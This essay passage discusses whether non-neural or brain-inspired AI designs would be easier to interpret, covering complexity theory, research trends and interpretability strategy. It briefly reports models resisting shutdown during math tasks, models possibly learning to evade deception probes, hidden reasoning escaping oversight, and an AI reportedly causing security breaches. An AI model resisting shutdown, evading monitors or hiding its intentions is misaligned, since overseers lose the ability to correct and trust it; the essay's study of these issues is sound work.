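The transformer's best-known competitors are state-space models. To choose its next word, a transformer compares the current token with every earlier one it can see, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons in each attention head. A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary, its state, and updates it once per token:

new state = *a* × old state + *b* × new input

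With *a* = 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten more tokens. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets the network adjust such coefficients for each token, so it can keep a name and quickly discard a filler word.

In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion parameters they had trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models did as well as the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from a long text, such as finding a number in a phone book, as one would expect from their limited memory. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. State-space layers such as Mamba's can therefore replace most of a transformer's attention layers, though the best model kept some of them.

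State-space layers probably don't make a model much easier or harder to interpret. If researchers hold the coefficients at the values the model used, they can calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributed to the state. But they still don't know why the model produced those values, and they have the same problem when they freeze attention patterns in a transformer.

### A synapse for currencies

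Pathway, an AI company, makes bolder claims about readability for its brain-inspired language model. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) describes a network of many neurons, with only about 5% active at a time and no negative activations. As the model reads, it strengthens the connection between two neurons when activity in one leads to activity in the other. These temporary connections, which Pathway calls synapses, are the model's memory of the text. Backpropagation still sets the permanent weights.

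Kosowski and colleagues found that an extended version matched a transformer of GPT-2's design on a translation task at every size they tested. Their whole study covers models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The result shows that the design works, but not that it can compete with current transformers, because GPT-2 dates from 2019.

Kosowski and colleagues also found a synapse that strengthened when a text mentioned a currency, whether the words were "British Pound" or "livre sterling". They tested it on 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics. Across all pairings of a currency sentence with a politics sentence, the synapse was stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time.

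This is good evidence about one synapse, but the researchers picked it by searching for connections that separated the two kinds of sentence. A small model of this type has 32,768 neurons and up to a billion possible pairs, so the search could succeed even if most synapses were uninterpretable. The test also can't rule out that the synapse responds to other subjects. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how many such synapses appear by chance. Sparse activity makes the model easier to study, since fewer neurons could have contributed to any one output.

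### Reasoning without written steps

Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to reason. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A network that reasons in hidden states passes those numbers from one step to the next and puts only the answer into words.

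In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues tested this with a method called Coconut, using the same small GPT-2 model for each comparison. On school mathematics problems the model got 42.9% right with written steps, 34.1% with hidden steps and 16.5% with none. On logic puzzles where exploring several paths at once helps, it got 97.0% right with hidden steps and 77.5% with written ones. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *BDH-CQ* that Coconut's gradual training schedule accounts for much of its success on the logic tasks.

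BDH-CQ, Pathway's hidden-state reasoner, reads the example grids of an ARC puzzle into its memory, then repeatedly transforms a hidden state before producing an answer. With only 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier version of the test, at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut in July. The two systems were not matched for size, and Luna is a general language model, while Engdahl and colleagues trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles.

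BDH-CQ doesn't write out its steps, so researchers had to infer how it reasons from its mistakes. On ten tasks about copying shapes, it got 19 of 30 grids right but solved all the grids in only two tasks, so it wasn't applying one rule consistently. A written explanation might have shown which rule it was using. Such explanations can leave out what determined an answer, but a reader can check them for errors or signs of bad intent. Checking hidden reasoning for these would require interpreting the network's states. Outsiders can't easily try this on BDH-CQ, because Pathway keeps its exact update rules secret and even the auditors, who were co-authors, had no access to the weights.

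### Spikes and other learning rules

Spiking networks resemble the brain more closely than standard neural networks do. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time, sends a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. On suitable chips this can save energy, because a silent neuron needs little computing. But the threshold makes training difficult, because a small change in a weight usually changes nothing and occasionally produces a whole extra pulse. Gradient descent therefore has no useful slope to follow, so engineers substitute an artificial one.

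The largest spiking language models show that the approach can be used at scale with help from conventional deep learning. In 2025 Chinese researchers released SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and reported performance comparable to open transformers. They built the smaller version by converting Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer from Alibaba, so it inherited much of its ability from that model. Its performance is therefore weak evidence that a spiking network could learn as much from scratch.

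Replacing backpropagation has proved even harder. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, who had said he wanted to throw it away, proposed the forward-forward algorithm. Each layer learns separately to be more active on real data than on fake data, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. Hinton reported that the algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised slightly less well on several toy problems.

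Neither using pulses nor training layers separately is enough to make a network interpretable. Pulses are easy to record because a neuron either fires or doesn't, but a concept can still be spread over the timing of many neurons' pulses. Layers that learn separately might be easier to study one at a time, but their weights would still be learned from data, and researchers would still have to work out what the layers do together.

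## Would a replacement be easier to understand?

The readable systems described so far can all do less than a large language model, and the hybrids that come close contain a neural network. So nobody can compare a language model with an equally capable readable system, and the debate relies on arguments about what such a system would have to contain.

### Facts about tyres

In August 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked what Yudkowsky could have in mind as an alternative to giant inscrutable matrices. An AI with general abilities has to know, for example, that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote this fact into the source code, they would also have to write that tyres come in many types, that some aren't black, and that mud hides the colour. They would have to do the same for everything else in the world, as Cyc's staff tried to, and the code would become far too long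 for anyone to understand.

If programmers don't write a fact into a system, a learning algorithm has to find it. That algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and Yudkowsky still considers GPT-3 inscrutable.

Storing the learned facts in another format doesn't obviously make them easier to understand. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Byrnes imagines a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with as many arrows between unlabelled nodes. A reader might learn that node 484,280,985 affects node 687,664,334 with a strength of 0.034. A much smaller graph couldn't hold enough information. With 175,000 numbers and an adult's vocabulary of about 20,000 words, the system would have fewer than nine numbers to store everything it knew about each word.

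### The labels on a causal graph

Causal graphs in textbooks look easy to understand. A standard one has five nodes: the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that the graph looks clear because of its labels, which play no part in the mathematics. With other labels, the same graph could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. With random strings as labels, it would look much less interpretable. To interpret a learned graph, researchers would have to work out which node stands for rain, and Wentworth sees this as the same job as working out what a neuron responds to.

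A graph is still informative without labels. A reader of the five-node graph can see that the season affects slipperiness only through the wet pavement, whatever the nodes are called. If each node has two possible values, the graph needs 11 numbers, while a table covering every combination needs 31. With 30 nodes and at most two causes each, the graph needs no more than 120 numbers and the table needs over a billion.

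A comment on Wentworth's post makes a related objection. A probabilistic program that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but people can't read either if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. Wentworth's title is therefore too strong for small models, and whether it holds for large ones depends on how much a better structure would shrink them.

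### The case for matrices

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), argued that a more readable alternative to neural networks probably doesn't exist, partly because general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, uniform units connected to each other. Animals became clever by acquiring more neurons, and flying species, which can't carry heavy heads, did it with smaller neurons. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for vision, speech and translation, which neural networks then overtook within a few years. 1a3orn doesn't call this proof but challenges sceptics to say what their own view predicts. The histories of brains and AI are less independent than they look, because artificial networks began as a model of the brain. Evolution also had only cells to build with, so it never tried the alternatives.

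1a3orn argues that if intelligence needs many connected units, matrices on a digital computer are the easiest form to inspect. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, which makes their interactions hard to follow, and on analogue hardware just reading the strength of one connection could be a major task. Researchers can copy a digital network's weights, switch off one neuron and run the same input again. This is an advantage over brains, but it doesn't show that matrices are easier to understand than ordinary programs.

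1a3orn also argues, much as Byrnes does, that any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent everything people write about, including things that don't exist. Such a model would therefore present "great initial interpretive difficulty" whatever its form. 1a3orn expects people to overcome this difficulty eventually, and compares today's researchers to astronomers in 1600 with Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, from which Kepler discovered his laws. But Kepler could summarise the tables in three laws because the planets follow simple rules, and there may be no equally short summary of everything people write about.

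Two experiments suggest that neural networks are hard to understand partly because of how they store what they learn, and not only because the world is complicated. The Alignment Research Center couldn't fully explain its 432-parameter network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers, although a programmer could write a readable program for that task in a few lines. The task is simple, so the difficulty must come from how training stored the solution. Gao and colleagues' sparse models also had much smaller circuits than dense models that handled Python code about equally well, so a model's form can greatly affect how easy it is to understand even when the subject stays the same. A replacement would still need as many facts about the world as a neural network, but it might store them more clearly.

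### Restricting how people build

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, answered Byrnes with an engineering rule of thumb. He argued that people who want a complex artefact to be secure should restrict how they build it, because securing something after building it by arbitrary methods is much harder. For example, proving that a program is secure can be quite easy if the programmer uses a suitable formal language, but it is far harder for a program file from the internet.

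It is easy to write a loop that counts to 100 and stops. But suppose a program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before stopping at 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this program stops for every starting number, and mathematicians had not proved it when Leahy wrote. Leahy wants methods of building systems that never introduce such a problem. Others in the discussion replied that mathematicians had proved a good deal about the Collatz process, and that computers had confirmed the conjecture for all numbers up to 2⁷¹, which covers any program whose starting numbers have at most 64 bits.

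Ordinary software provides more practical support for Leahy's rule. *Safe Coding* (2025), by Google's security engineers, traces many dangerous vulnerabilities to programming constructs that are safe only if the developer meets certain conditions. For example, a program that reads the eleventh entry of a ten-entry list may return whatever is next in the computer's memory, such as a password. Whether this can happen may depend on code elsewhere in a large program, which makes it hard to check. A language that stops every attempt to read past the end of a list prevents this fault in every program written in it.

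This works because engineers can define the fault exactly without knowing what the program is for. Nobody has an equally exact definition of deceiving a user. A program that never reads past the end of a list can still be impossible to follow, so Leahy's rule is a way to prove chosen properties but doesn't necessarily make the whole system readable.

Developers would also have to find a restricted method that can still learn. The difficulty, according to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology, things will just look like a mess*, is that pushing a network only gently towards a readable form leaves it about as messy as before, while pushing hard severely impairs it. The post's example is sparsity, with the same huge increase in computing that Gao and colleagues estimated. A developer might still find a workable setting in between by trial and error, according to the post.

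### Making only part of the system readable

Some researchers would settle for a readable learning procedure. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but expects it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. The essay, which Wyeth calls intuitive speculation, relies partly on an analogy with compression. If a file still contains a pattern, a better compressor can use it to shorten the file, so a perfectly compressed file looks random. Knowledge packed as tightly as possible would look random too.

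Yet a compressed file of a novel also looks like noise, and anyone with the right software can restore and read it. Designers also don't have to compress knowledge as much as possible. Ordinary English uses many more letters than it needs, which helps people read it, and a designer could likewise use extra storage to keep a system's knowledge clear.

Wyeth also doubts that short code makes it easier to tell what a system is optimising. Pretraining trains a transformer to predict the next token, but the resulting model may have developed other aims. Wyeth still expects a deeper theory of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, because people could choose more wisely what the algorithms optimise.

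Another hope is that the learning algorithm would store every concept in a known, readable format, so people could look up any one of them even if there were a billion. A bank clerk can similarly find one account in seconds without reading the whole customer database. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues built a program that learned a new handwritten character from a single example and stored it as a set of pen strokes. People could read the result because the researchers had chosen strokes as the building blocks. Nobody has a similar set of building blocks for the whole world. If the system invented its own, they would have no names, so researchers would again have to work out what each one stood for.

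The least demanding proposal is to make a system's goals readable and accept that its knowledge isn't. A very capable AI would know many things that people don't, so they couldn't expect to understand everything it knows, but its goals might be short enough to check. AlphaGo had a partial split of this kind, since people could read its search but not its network's judgement of positions. According to *limits to legibility*, that judgement was the most important part of its reasoning.

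Winning at Go has an exact definition, but the meaning of most goals depends on the system's knowledge. Suppose an AI's readable goal is to maximise the number of living trees, and its concept of a living tree also covers convincing plastic ones. The goal would look fine to an inspector, but the AI might fill a park with plastic trees. The AI would also start felling trees if it mistakenly believed that felling one would make a thousand grow. People would have to check at least the concepts and beliefs that the goal depends on, which is still much less work than checking everything the system knows. Today's language models don't separate knowledge from decision-making, because the same weights determine both.

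### Legg's theorem

Some people cite a mathematical result to argue that a powerful AI must be hard to understand. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself have roughly that complexity.

A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

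The proof uses a contrarian program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess. For example, if the predictor guesses 0 at the start and then always repeats the last digit, the contrarian outputs 1, the predictor guesses 1, the contrarian outputs 0, and so on. The predictor gets every digit of 101010… wrong, even though the pattern is simple.

The contrarian is only slightly longer than the predictor because it is the predictor plus an instruction to reverse the answer. If that instruction takes 50 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor always fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore be at least about 999,950 bits long.

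The theorem doesn't show that an AI must become less readable as it becomes more capable, because it applies to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, and no useful AI has to do that. Legg also shows that a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever.

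Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence a computer can generate in a reasonable time. It tries all short programs, which makes it too slow to use. After 100 digits, it would run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A practical predictor needs a time limit, and a contrarian with slightly more time can still defeat it. The theorem therefore doesn't show how complex a practical AI has to be for the tasks people care about.

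The theorem also measures only the learner's own program, not what the program learns from data. Wyeth applies it to trained language models, which can learn new patterns from a prompt. This is reasonable because a trained model's weights are part of the program that reads the prompt, but a language model doesn't learn every sequence up to its own complexity either.

Complexity doesn't determine readability. An encyclopaedia contains a huge amount of information, but a reader can look up tyres without knowing the rest. The Collatz program can be described in one sentence, yet as of 2025 nobody had proved that it always stops. Unlike an encyclopaedia, though, an AI has to act on what it contains. It may combine thousands of facts in one decision, and a person who could read each fact might still be unable to follow the decision.

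Legg also proved that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even if it does. This limit applies only to proofs of that very broad ability, so it doesn't rule out a proof that a medical system never exceeds a maximum dose.

### Which questions are hard to answer

Computer scientists have also compared models by how much work it takes to answer exact questions about them. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for an old account, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with everything except a home has 9 points. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is losing the job, which leaves 4 points. One smallest sufficient reason for the approval is the job and the savings, which together give 8 points whatever the other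 answers are. Sorting the applicant's points by size is enough to find both.

A hidden neuron in a network might respond to savings only for people without a job, so no fixed ranking of the inputs works. A program might have to try a great many of the roughly 17 trillion ways to choose 10 inputs out of 100.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard it is to answer such questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "easy" means a computer can always answer the question in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe.

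| Question | Decision tree | One weighted sum | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard | easy | harder still |
| Is this particular reason sufficient? | easy | easy | hard |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to a yes? | easy | hard | hard |

These results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain, but simple models don't do well on every question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason can be hard even for a decision tree. Counting the combinations exactly is hard for a weighted sum, though a computer can estimate the number efficiently, which it can't do for networks in general. Barceló and colleagues note that the ranking depends on the questions, and they don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the only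 one.

The problem remains even if approximate answers are accepted. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) allowed a reason to hold with a chosen probability instead of always. Finding a small reason was still infeasible in general, and so was finding one reasonably close in size to the smallest. They studied Boolean circuits, which are explicit logic that combines yes-or-no values using AND, OR and NOT. Replacing a network with logic therefore wouldn't by itself make such questions easy. The designers would also have to restrict the form of the logic, much as Leahy recommends.

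Restricting a model's form can make the model enormous. A decision tree needs more than a billion endpoints to decide whether an odd number of 30 switches are on. A network can do it with 30 hidden neurons by extending the two-neuron design that detects when exactly one input is on. Even if answering a question about the tree takes little computation relative to the tree's size, it may be impractical because the tree is so large.

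*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) asked similar questions about the neurons inside a network. It is hard to find the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the network's output for one input, and harder to find the smallest set that does so for all inputs. Making the network shallower doesn't solve the problem. It is easy to find neurons that are active for one list of inputs and inactive for another. This fits what happened in 2026, when researchers made faster progress on naming neurons than on explaining how they interact.

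Brains are difficult to understand in the same way. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest group of neurons that can produce a behaviour on its own is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a very large class, even when the neurons are simple and have few connections.

Adolfi and colleagues also found a useful compromise. A researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one deleted. The remaining circuit works, and at least one of its neurons is essential, though others may be unnecessary. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 tests. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods produce circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits often contain unnecessary neurons and stop matching the network on new inputs.

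These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every network, but one might still work for most of the networks that training produces. Computer scientists regularly solve large practical cases of problems that are hard in this sense, and the one-input circuit problem can be converted into a logic puzzle for which good software exists. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but said in 2025 that the evidence so far was against it. Arora and colleagues later found a circuit of about 200 neurons for choosing a verb, which is more encouraging, although they didn't show that it was the smallest.

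### Which inputs need an explanation

People who disagree about replacements often differ on what someone needs to be able to read. Byrnes and 1a3orn have the stronger case if the aim is to understand everything a system knows, because any equally knowledgeable system would contain too much to take in. Leahy's approach looks more promising for looking up one fact or proving one property, where the form of the system matters a great deal. Its success depends on whether a restricted system can keep a network's abilities at a cost somebody would pay. The sparse networks are the best test so far for language models, and they were far too expensive.

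The answer also depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. In the nine-number toy network, neuron B is active only when both inputs are on. If both inputs were never on together, "the output is the sum of the inputs" would be a complete explanation without any mention of B.

testingthewaters made this point about Goodfire's neuron descriptions in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which prompts and documents they came from. The post contains no experiment but lists harder material to try: gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), rare tokens that make models behave oddly, and randomly generated puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests a simple test, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone.

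The same test would work for a replacement. AlexNot's programs are readable, but they only have to describe changes to coloured grids, while a language model has to respond to anything a person types. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give both the same wide range of inputs and measure how well people could predict what each system would do.

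## How the assumptions steer research

A fair comparison with deep learning needs a well-developed alternative, and few people are trying to build one. Critics of deep learning often blame a feedback loop in which people believe that only neural networks can reach advanced AI, so they give networks most of the money, chips, tools and students. Those resources produce better results, which strengthen the belief. The rival explanation is that researchers chose neural networks simply because the networks produced better results.

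### Choosing a method without believing in it

Economists have studied such loops in other technologies. A widely used technology attracts investment in skills and equipment that suit it, which makes it more attractive still, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) applies the economists' theories to AI. It also cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers keep working on the dominant technology even though everyone would gain if some of them kept developing an alternative.

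Suppose a doctoral student has a 60% chance of a publishable result with a neural network and a 10% chance with program search. Success with program search would be worth 20 times as much to the field, so its expected value is 2, compared with 0.6 for the network. But most of that benefit would go to people who later built on the work. If success with program search helped the student's career only twice as much, its expected value to the student would be 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the network. The student would sensibly choose the network even without believing it is the only way to advanced AI.

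Many researchers seem to doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean human-level ability across almost all tasks. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, 67% of them from universities and 19% from companies. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought this outcome was unlikely or very unlikely. Participants chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% those on *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on general intelligence drew a similar share, the 76% represents about 110 to 130 people.

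The surveyed researchers' doubts about scaling are weak evidence about the future, because the survey came before the gains of 2026. They are better evidence of what researchers believed while most of the field was already working on neural networks. Someone could also doubt scaling and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed. But the survey makes it hard to argue that academics chose deep learning because they thought its current form was enough. Investors and company leaders, who control far more money, may have been more confident that it was.

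### Money, tools and better results

Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of institutional participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields. Company papers concentrated on language, vision, product recommendations and using graphics chips efficiently, and less on symbolic methods or statistics outside deep learning. They were also more likely to mention shared code, which makes a method easier for others to adopt.

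Students have had growing opportunities to publish deep learning research. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference dedicated to deep learning, in 2013 (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, 2025). It accepted 198 papers for its main programme in 2017 and 3,703 in 2025.

Investors gave LeCun's AMI Labs about five times what Cyc spent in four decades, which shows they are willing to back an alternative to language models. But AMI's design is also a neural network, so its funding doesn't show that they would back an alternative to deep learning.

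There is good evidence, including scaling laws, that neural networks improve with more resources, but the money spent on expert systems shows that this depends on the method. Benchmarks may strengthen the link between resources and results by rewarding methods that improve with scale. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises work by Koch and Peterson, who found that several other approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined quickly as deep learning grew rapidly around 2014. They partly blame tests that measure little besides accuracy. If publication depends on a record score, improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one. *Position* (2026), an essay on how the field should judge research, adds that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported improvement.

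Noise of that sort can explain a small gain on a leaderboard, but not the wide margin by which a network won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a good deal of stigma and that only striking results on a test everyone understood changed people's minds. So the last link, from results to belief, has good support. But these results overturned the prevailing belief, which the loop is supposed to protect.

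### Has AI research narrowed?

If the loop were strong, research should have become less varied. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in preprints posted up to August 2020. Software sorted the AI papers by the words in their abstracts and found 557 usable topics. They then measured diversity in several ways. One measure, the Rao–Stirling index, adds up the following for every pair of topics:

(share of papers on the first topic) × (share on the second) × (distance between them)

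Topics are close together if they often occur in the same paper. Suppose a field divides its papers equally between image recognition and theorem proving, and the distance between them is 0.9. Its diversity index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. A second field has ten equally popular topics, all 0.3 apart. These topics form 45 pairs, so the field's index is 45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.135. A measure based only on how papers are spread over topics would rank the second field as more diverse.

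On both kinds of measure, the diversity of research topics rose strongly after 2012, in the first years of deep learning's success, and stopped rising around 2017. But topics associated with symbolic methods lost share, and research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. The institutions with the least diverse research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single institutions were very uncertain.

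These measures capture differences in subject rather than method. A paper on medical scans and one on self-driving cars can use nearly the same network, so a field could appear to be diversifying while it applies one method to more and more subjects.

The data also end before ChatGPT's release, but *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers at five leading conferences up to 2025, using keywords taken mostly from titles.

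| Year | All papers | With a language-model keyword | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | over 8,393 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 16,080 |

The share of papers about language models rose from under 4% to 19% in three years. The number of other papers nearly doubled, so language models did not replace other research. Many of those other papers were also about neural networks. Diffusion models, which usually generate images, accounted for about 2,100 papers in 2025.

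Some subjects shrank in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared 2022–2024 with the previous three years and found that the five topics in steepest decline were all in machine learning. They included both classical inference and the training of deep networks, so deep learning displacing its rivals doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Counting only conference papers probably exaggerates the dominance of deep learning. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), conferences favour deep learning and robotics, while AI journals give more attention to expert systems and fuzzy logic (which lets a statement be partly true). Changes in wording can also make research look more uniform than it is. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that health and life science papers had grown more alike since 2022, but removing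 105 stock phrases eliminated much of the change. The same study found that diversity held steady in physics and mathematics, while computer science was concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. AI research has probably narrowed since 2022, but counts of papers can't show whether belief or good results caused it.

### How far to aim at understanding

The belief that nobody can understand neural networks could sustain itself in a similar way. If researchers expect to fail, few will try, and networks will stay mysterious. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that machine learning tends to judge a model's output and ignore what happens inside it. But pessimism hadn't kept researchers out of his own field, which had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Nanda even thought it was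 too popular compared with other work on AI safety.

Optimists about interpretability had set ambitious goals. In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The date mattered because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems worked.

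Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month later in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". They pointed to several methods that had attracted excitement and then disappointed, and doubted that anyone could compress a model of about a terabyte into an explanation a person could grasp. They wrote that researchers should start with patterns across the whole network, as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule. This is a strong argument against a complete account of a network, but a weaker one against checking a single property, which may not require understanding the rest.

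Nanda had come to a position between these two. He said that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, and that he now saw a high chance of a moderately important contribution instead of a low chance of an enormous one. His reasons included experiments in which his team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are much simpler. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total might indicate that a request is harmful. The probes detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders did. They are also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas having another language model read everything might cost a hundred times as much. The team's sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models had taken 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3.

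Sometimes even simpler methods were enough. Another group had shown models resisting shutdown while working on math problems, which looked like self-preservation. A member of Nanda's team read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.

Nanda suggested that noticing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be very useful alongside other safeguards. That would catch 81% of cases. If a second safeguard caught 80% of the rest, fewer than 4% would get past both. This figure depends on the two failing independently, and a model good at hiding its intentions might defeat both at once.

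Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. In December it published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", which recommended starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress on a task. That same month, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious goal of understanding networks in depth. Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center also kept looking for deeper explanations, so the field divided its efforts but did not abandon that goal.

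### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Investors were interested in interpretability before Cammarata's October essay. The startup Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* dates that valuation to February 2026.

That summer, OpenAI's staff were struggling to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times during this period. The price in the headline was at least four times the February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability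 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, but the essay can't have started the talks, which had begun by the summer. The breaches gave OpenAI a practical reason to want explanations, whether or not networks turned out to be as tidy as Cammarata thinks.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from Goodfire and three other organisations would work inside the company. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly declined an offer because it thought it could be more useful in another way. He thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

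Longterm Wiki describes a dispute among safety researchers about Goodfire's plan to use interpretability during training. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. Developers would then have lost an independent check. However, this kind of training might let them correct a fault directly, before it shows up in behaviour.

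### Programmes that reject an assumption

David Chapman rejects both assumptions in *Better without AI*. He wants researchers to study what trained systems do when people use them. *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024) calls for an understanding that is "run-time, task-relevant, and algorithmic". For a program that reads X-rays, this would mean working out the steps from picture to diagnosis. A related episode, *Do AI As Science Instead* (2024), argues that the best scientific work on AI has mostly treated models as black boxes and studied how training behaves, which tells users little. Much of the later research on circuits and neurons is the kind of work Chapman wanted. But AI companies did a large part of it and used it to study and improve neural networks, which he wants to replace.

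In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI". The approach uses a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's proposed action meets that definition. The AI can remain a black box, as in the Lean proofs. For a power grid, the verifier might prove that a plan never overloads a cable. If the model of the grid omits that cables carry less current in hot weather, a cable may still fail even though the proof is valid.

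Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop this idea. In late 2025 the agency dropped a planned second phase of funding for machine learning and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, partly because ordinary frontier models were improving quickly. The programme therefore came to depend more on neural networks built by others.

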